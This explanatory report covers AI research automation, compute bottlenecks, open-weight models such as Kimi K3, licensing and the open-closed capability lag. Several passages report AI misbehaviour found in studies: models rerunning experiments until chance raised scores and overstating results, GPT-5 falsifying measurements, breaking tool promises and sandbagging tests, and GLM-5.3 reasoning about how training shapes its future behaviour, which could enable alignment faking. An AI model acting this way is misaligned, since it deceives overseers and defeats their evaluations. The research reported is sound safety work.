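Whitfill and Wu ask whether AI that matches human researchers could, without additional compute, set off an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement in methods. If σ is above one, an explosion requires the returns to research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and earlier estimates of those returns are mixed. If σ is below one, an explosion requires each advance to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have started one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

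The formula treats AI labour as separate from compute, although AI systems that do research also run on chips. If a company's compute is fixed, running more copies of a model leaves less for their experiments unless each copy needs less compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

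### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute readily replace each other.

The second version assumes that useful experiments must grow with frontier models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This gives σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

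Neither estimate is reliable. If the first formula were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer, but doing so reversed it. Companies may have bought more compute because they expected larger models to work better, whatever the price of labour. The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI, but spending on other R&D compute was about nine times the spending on final runs, according to Denain and Wu's figures. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio were really constant, but assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

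Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published before these estimates, calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to such an explosion. A common reply is that good researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second formula accounts for this by including the number of small experiments that can replace a frontier-sized one. If that number is fixed, the bottleneck remains, but AI could ease it by learning more from small experiments than people do.

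Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the estimates as inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### AI systems as researchers in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how well AI uses scarce experiment compute on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

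Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. If the same advantage held in frontier research, it would be worth about 11 months of growth in the chip supply. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

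The tasks are also easier to work on than much frontier research, because they are small and a fast, accurate score shows whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the benchmark provides little evidence about invention and does not show that the models are worse at it than people.

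Other tests come closer to measuring invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to devise a new training method. The goal was to match the gain from a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Sol achieved 15% of the gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the full gain, so carrying out the idea was difficult too.

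This was a test of one invention, but a study of open-ended research found something similar. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Models also made worse choices than human researchers on *TASTE* (2026), a set of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. One critic objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, while the models could not.

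A developer short of chips could therefore already use AI to get more out of known methods and save a good deal of compute. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 came from the transformer and DeepMind's scaling advice. These tests have not yet shown that AI can produce advances of that kind.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe AI's contribution to their research differently. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind said in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself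 Yet* (2026). The lab attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

The two reports can both be right, because one measures AI's share of the work and the other measures the speed of progress. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all of it would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Waiting for experiments would reduce the gain further. Google DeepMind's experience is consistent with compute limiting research, but also with AI mostly doing the less important coding.

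Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to raise research productivity before progress could accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They put the threshold at about 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude models had gained about 16 points on the index since early 2025. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high.

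The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is based on the assumptions that research inputs triple each year and that better methods add about 7 points a year to the index. The second figure is close to what Ho and colleagues' split between compute and methods implies. If better methods accounted for all 14 points a year that the best models have gained since late 2024, the threshold would be about 8%, and a true gain of 9% would exceed it. Their conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the margin could be small.

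Tadepalli reaches even odds in a different way. For progress to accelerate on fixed compute and staff, AI must take over new research tasks fast enough and also get more work out of each chip fast enough. The second condition requires each doubling of total research to more than double the work a chip can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration occurs in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli models only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training would lower these odds.

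## What others can do once weights are released

Anyone who downloads a finished model pays only to run it, but running the largest open-weight models takes far more hardware than most people own.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because it is both very capable and very large. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (16 July 2026), Moonshot ranked the model behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among those it tested. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and Moonshot published them on 27 July.

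### The hardware needed to run a model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. Multiplying the number of weights by the bits per weight, then dividing by eight, gives the memory in bytes. For K3:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Chips with 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |
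| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |

Moonshot released K3 in a format that stores most of the weights in 4 bits. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 chips. Some of the extra size comes from parts that Moonshot left in a more precise format. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists these parts, which include the layers that relate tokens to one another and the part that handles images.

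Engineers call this compression quantisation. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so in K3's format each group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor, which also takes up some space. Each weight is a simple number, such as 1.5, 2 or 3, multiplied by that factor. If the factor is 1/128, a weight of 0.021 rounds to 3/128, or about 0.023. Errors like this can make a model worse. Moonshot reduced this loss of quality by simulating the rounding during fine-tuning and later training, so the weights could adjust to it. Anyone who has the weights can compress them further. At 2 bits each, K3 would fit on nine chips, but the rounding would be much coarser, and the user would have to test how much ability the model had lost.

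K3 uses only a small share of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, about 104 billion weights are active for each token. Processing a token therefore takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP, one twenty-seventh of what it would take if every weight were active. But the next token may need different experts, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

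Twenty chips would leave only 40 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. For efficiency, Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely connected chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 64 would cost about $3,070 a day, enough to buy 205 million tokens of output from Moonshot at its launch price of $15 per million. At that rental price, running K3 privately saves money only for very heavy users.

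Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance a year or less later. In the fuller text, archived by the Longterm Wiki, the delay is 6 to 12 months and the card is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The models have up to 40 billion weights, which take about 20 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. By contrast, K3's files would fill the memory of 49 such cards.

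The two results are compatible because the model that runs on a gaming card is a newer, smaller one with similar scores. Someone with a single card could not run K3, but might within a year be able to run a model about as good. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in practical ability may be longer. The finding also predates the 2026 models, which need memory for much more text when they carry out long agentic tasks.

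### Private use and adaptation

Running a model privately lets a hospital or law firm use it without sending records to another company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also mentions places without a reliable internet connection and languages that closed developers neglect. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in the subject.

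Private hosting does not remove every worry about data. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports a warning from the Stanford computer scientist James Landay that users may not know whether a model will "phone home". A file of weights cannot send data by itself, but an agent with internet access could. An organisation with sensitive data would therefore need to restrict the model's connections as well as run it on its own machines.

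Fine-tuning takes more memory than inference. A common setup uses about 16 bytes for each weight, to hold the weight, its latest correction and running averages that steady the corrections. For K3 that would be about 45 terabytes, which would take about 560 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Methods that need less memory train only a small share of the weights.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes one such method, which trains only the experts that already specialise in a subject. The researchers found these experts by using a second model to classify tokens decoded from them. In Kimi-VL, a much smaller Moonshot model, they chose 560 experts for mathematics, 301 for medicine and 349 for remote sensing. After training on the subjects one after another, the model averaged 48.0%, against 47.4% with ordinary fine-tuning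 of all the weights and 45.0% with randomly chosen experts. Ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better on remote sensing, so the two methods are about equal in quality, but training only the specialists was 1.53 times as fast. An ordinary hosted service would not allow this experiment, because customers cannot inspect the experts or choose which ones to train.

With enough compute, further training can improve a model broadly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, as K3 with much more compute used in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Other companies had been able to download K3 for about three months by then, but they would have needed the chips and a similar collection of training tasks to do the same. Moonshot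 has since released the new weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Why Moonshot released K3

Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. In March, CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) had reported an earlier shortage, in which the company's quota for software requests tightened and some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in spending to get priority.

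Publishing the weights let other companies serve K3 on their own chips. Willison counted seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release, most of them charging the same prices as Moonshot. A few days earlier, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, had told Krywko that opening the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had built. American export controls restrict the advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, which Chan thinks makes the strategy more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

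When other companies host Moonshot's released models, their chips help Moonshot only with inference. Moonshot cannot train its next model on those chips, but each customer who uses another host frees some of Moonshot's own capacity for other work.

According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap. Some customers also refuse to send sensitive data to a system that a Chinese company controls, so they can use K3 only if someone other than Moonshot runs it. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot says it aims to spread advanced AI faster and promote research toward AGI. The company may well believe in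 these aims, but the commercial reasons fit its choice of licence better.

### What licences restrict

Moonshot released its K2 model in July 2025. The licence's main extra condition was that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The K3 licence adds that a company selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

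Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company that resells models is above that threshold, and Moonshot can probably get a share of the revenue in return for its agreement. Organisations should still be able to run K3 for their own purposes without paying. Hosts may add their own conditions. Databricks, for example, forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their outputs to train competing models. Some developers set far fewer conditions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including resale.

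Moonshot's condition is easiest to enforce against large hosts, because they advertise what they sell. But the American government could prohibit a host's contract with a Chinese company. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that courts might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information. That defense is harder to make for a paid agreement, so Moonshot's attempt to earn money from K3 exposes its hosts to a greater risk of sanctions.

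### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can release a model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update, outside evaluators found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but Tse and colleagues note that it helps only where downstream developers choose to install it.

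Copies of released weights remain usable after the original download is removed. If every large host dropped K3, far fewer people could use it, because few have 20 suitable chips. But the existing copies would become easier to run as hardware improved.

A developer therefore has to find serious problems before releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that it planned to release them about two weeks after launching the model as a service. This delay gives the developer time to see how people use the model while it can still block them. It doesn't address problems that emerge later, or users who remove the safeguards from their own copies.

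### Safety experiments that need weights

Safety researchers can learn a lot from a model's answers, but some experiments require access to its internal calculations. If researchers suspect that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, they can use the weights to record the numbers passing between its layers during obvious tests and during ordinary work, and find the typical difference. They can then subtract that difference while the model takes a new test. If its behaviour gets worse, they have evidence that recognising the test was part of the cause. Researchers who see only the answers could compare behaviour in the two settings, but could not make this change.

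Researchers also need weights, or a service with unusually few restrictions on fine-tuning, to test whether further training removes a safeguard. To measure a model's loss on a chosen text, they need the probability it gave to every token, which hosted services seldom provide in full. Ivanov's study of progress at a fixed perplexity used open-weight models, as did Cheng and colleagues' comparison of a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning.

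Fixed weights make such results easier to check. The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and then nobody outside can repeat an earlier experiment. With a downloaded copy, a second team can use the same weights years later. That team also needs the original prompts, software and settings, since a more compressed version of the model might answer differently.

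In October 2026, Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, read transcripts of an open-weight model's reasoning from standard tests of behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect future training. For instance, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action, if rewarded, would make similar actions more likely later. The test environments contained no mention of training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning.

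A model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them afterwards. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. The researchers' best guess is that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

This study depended more on access to the model's full reasoning than on access to its weights. Developers of closed models often show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model can read everything it writes. Other teams can also investigate the result further in the same model, for instance by looking for what caused it internally.

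Researchers have also tested whether developers can make open-weight models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In an experiment reviewed by Casper and colleagues, O'Brien and others filtered out text related to biological threats in several stages. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training the model, and the model knew much less about the subject as a result, but the filter also removed many harmless documents. Related work suggests that these safeguards survive later fine-tuning better when the filter covers a whole field of science than when it targets something simpler, such as toxic language. Another team found that one version of filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Developers often don't report how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

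### Whether researchers need the best models

The filtering experiments weaken one argument for releasing frontier models, because researchers can do this kind of work on smaller models they train themselves. Weaker open models are also improving. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open-source family that includes a model with 375 billion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights would fit on three 80-gigabyte chips, and far more universities could run this model than could run K3. The K2-Horizon model beat both GPT-5.6 versions it was compared with on a banking task for agents, although closed models were clearly better at advanced science.

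However, results from a weaker model may not carry over to a stronger one. For example, to reason about how training will change it, a model must understand something about training and apply this to its own situation. Researchers who studied only less capable models might never see this reasoning, or might see a simpler form of it.

Supervised access to closed models avoids this problem. In 2025 OpenAI let Apollo Research test GPT-5 before release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes falsified measurements to hide a regulatory violation, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities. It deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3.

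Access of this kind can also include more than the final weights. Højmark and Newman say that researchers need to study a model's reasoning about training throughout a training run, because studying the finished model is not enough. OpenAI has done this with one of its own models, using Apollo Research's tests. By the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning about tests and rewards was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers could not easily tell whether it thought it was being tested. Someone with only the final weights could not have watched this develop. By December 2026, Apollo had announced a pilot with OpenAI that works toward placing evaluators inside the company.

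Supporters of open weights reply that a developer who grants access decides who gets it, what they may examine and when it ends. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company. With public weights, a researcher the developer would never have chosen can check its claims and publish the results. Supervised access is better for learning how a behaviour arises in training, but it gives researchers much less independence.

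The cost of hardware limits that independence too. A university group without 20 spare chips would have to study K3 through a hosting company, and an ordinary host returns only the text the model generates. The group would no longer need Moonshot's permission, but it still could not examine the model's internals unless someone lent it the compute.

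## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and why

Open-weight models trail the most capable closed models. The capability lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months, mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

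### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score on a test and the release of the first open-weight model to reach it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025. The lag on those scores was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

This calculation starts with an open model and measures back to the closed model it matched. A forward-looking calculation would start with today's best closed model and measure how long an open model takes to match it. People planning ahead usually want the second figure, but nobody can know it until the open model arrives. Averaging past catch-up times is a misleading substitute because it leaves out closed models that haven't been matched yet. Suppose closed models set records in January and March, and by June an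 open model has matched only the January record, after four months. The average completed lag is four months, even though the March record might go unmatched for another year. Dating each lag from the open model's release avoids this bias, but it gives only the backward-looking figure.

The backward-looking lag also grows each day until a better open model is released, so a figure quoted on release day is the lowest that model will have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no open model had done better in the meantime. The original K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no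 other open model passed it before K3.1 Pro, the lag grew to 195 days and averaged nearly five months over that period.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months on its capabilities index since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, while DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

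Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The increase from the earlier study may not be real, because the method changed. The earlier study averaged the lag over levels of the index, while the later one averaged it over days and so included the lag's growth between releases.

Both studies treat an open model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the 2026 figure rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. But the uncertainty around K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the looser rule it can count as matching stronger, more recent models. The six-month figure fits better with the average score gap of 8 points, which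 is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that the best models have been gaining.

Two government bodies have estimated the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* the same year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity. Mozilla, which favours open models, fitted trends to METR's time horizons in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the lag on each at regular steps, usually every 5 percentage points, and separated benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

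| Source | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many, combined | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Many, combined | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Best available, 2026 | 9 public | 4 to 6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Best available, 2026 | 8 private | 8 to 10 |
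| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Many, combined | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Best available, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Many, combined | 3 |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because the leading open model changes. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI estimated a gap of six months for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June.

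A lag of a given length also matters more when the frontier moves faster. Models that did not reason at length typically improved by 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At the later rate of 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of nearly 5. In July 2026, Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now".

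### Why the estimates disagree

The results in the table differ most between public and private tests. Open-weight developers seem to train more than closed developers do on public test questions, or on very similar tasks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. It also scored well below Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

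On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8's 90.9%. All five models that CAISI compared scored between 90% and 96%, so the test is too easy to separate them, whether or not they trained on its questions. GLM-5.2's lead therefore need not be due to contamination. Public tests are more likely to be too easy because they tend to be older and better known.

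Hosting faults could also make open models look worse on private tests. Test owners don't want to send their questions to the developer, so they often run open models through other hosting companies, whose copies sometimes have small errors that lower the scores. CAISI largely ruled this out by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. The PortBench gap remained, so hosting faults cannot explain all of the difference. Settings also affect the scores of a correctly hosted model, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

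Private tests can favour closed models too. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, and if that helped its models reach a score early, that benchmark overstates the lag. The lag of 8 to 10 months measured on private tests may therefore be somewhat too high, just as the lag measured on public tests is probably too low.

Whether an open model trails closed ones at all can depend on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Moonshot launched K3, reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the two government institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached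 step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the best American models turned about 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target, and K3 did so with none.

The measured lag varies even within cybersecurity. On short tasks that each tested one skill, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports on three newer simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag on those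 networks was about five months.

All these figures date closed models from their public release, but developers have the models earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, reached Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. If the February date is right, the public got weights at that level more than nine months after Anthropic had a model that good. The extra time is important for judging how far ahead the leading companies are, though it matters little to someone choosing between products.

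### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Most open-weight developers have far less compute than the leading closed ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. Epoch AI also calculates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

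Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold disadvantage in compute lowers it less than one might expect. At the slope that Ho and colleagues measured on Llama models, ten times less compute lowers a model's score by about 9 index points, or nearly eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the gap in points stays constant. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suggests that this may be why the lag has held at around six months, when many experts had expected the American companies' resources to widen it.

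Some open-weight developers do better than this calculation predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model scored 148.2 in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, with perhaps eleven times as much compute, though that figure is speculative. The difference in compute alone would predict a gap of about 10 points, but the actual gap was about 2. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, almost six months of general progress in methods would explain about 3 of the 8 points by which Kimi K2.5 beat the prediction. If these estimates are right, Moonshot must have gained the other 5 in some other way.

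Ho considers three ways to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A developer could invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. None of these narrows the gap unless it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps its rivals.

Ho thinks richer companies probably innovate faster, because OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer, are more useful to companies that can train at large scale. Richer companies can also hire away researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. There is still a reasonable case that scarcity encourages invention. DeepSeek developed a way to shrink the memory a model needs for long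 texts and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

Developers do copy each other's models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, with little public information about how it worked. Their version scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for the original, and used about half the compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of o1. Knowing that something is possible saves developers years of work on approaches that fail.

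A company that copies a method still has to work out the details and then run the training. If the run takes three months, the company finishes three months behind, even if it understood the method perfectly at the start. Richer companies also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their weights and papers. Copying therefore helps keep the lag down to months but does little to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

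### How distillation works

Distillation, the third route, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a developer that wants to improve its model at mathematics sends many problems to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the full answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it. A program checks the final results and discards answers with wrong results. The developer then trains its own pre-trained model, the student, to predict the saved answers token by token, using the same loss as in pre-training.

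In the original form of distillation, the student model is trained on the probability the teacher model gave to every possible token. If the teacher gave 70% to "so" and 25% to "therefore", the student learns that both are good choices, whereas the teacher's text contains only one. Outsiders who use a hosted model usually get only the text.

A student model can still learn a great deal from a teacher model's text alone. The teacher's answer shows every step, including steps the student would rarely find by itself, while reinforcement learning gives the student only a score for the whole answer.

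DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. One pass through that text takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a student model with 14 billion weights. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12,000 times as much. That ratio overstates the difference, because it leaves out the 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP Alibaba had already used to pre-train the student. With pre-training included, the student took 40% as much compute as R1.

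| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of R1's ability a distilled model retains depends on the test. The smallest distilled model retains most of R1's score on MATH, where R1 is nearly perfect, but only about a third on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

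For the same reason, the estimated saving in compute varies with the test. Ho finds that these students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. There is less evidence about broad ability. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require factual knowledge.

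Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a wide range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. A fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold, which at the Llama slope equals about 4 index points, or three months. This rough calculation gives a lag about as long as researchers observe.

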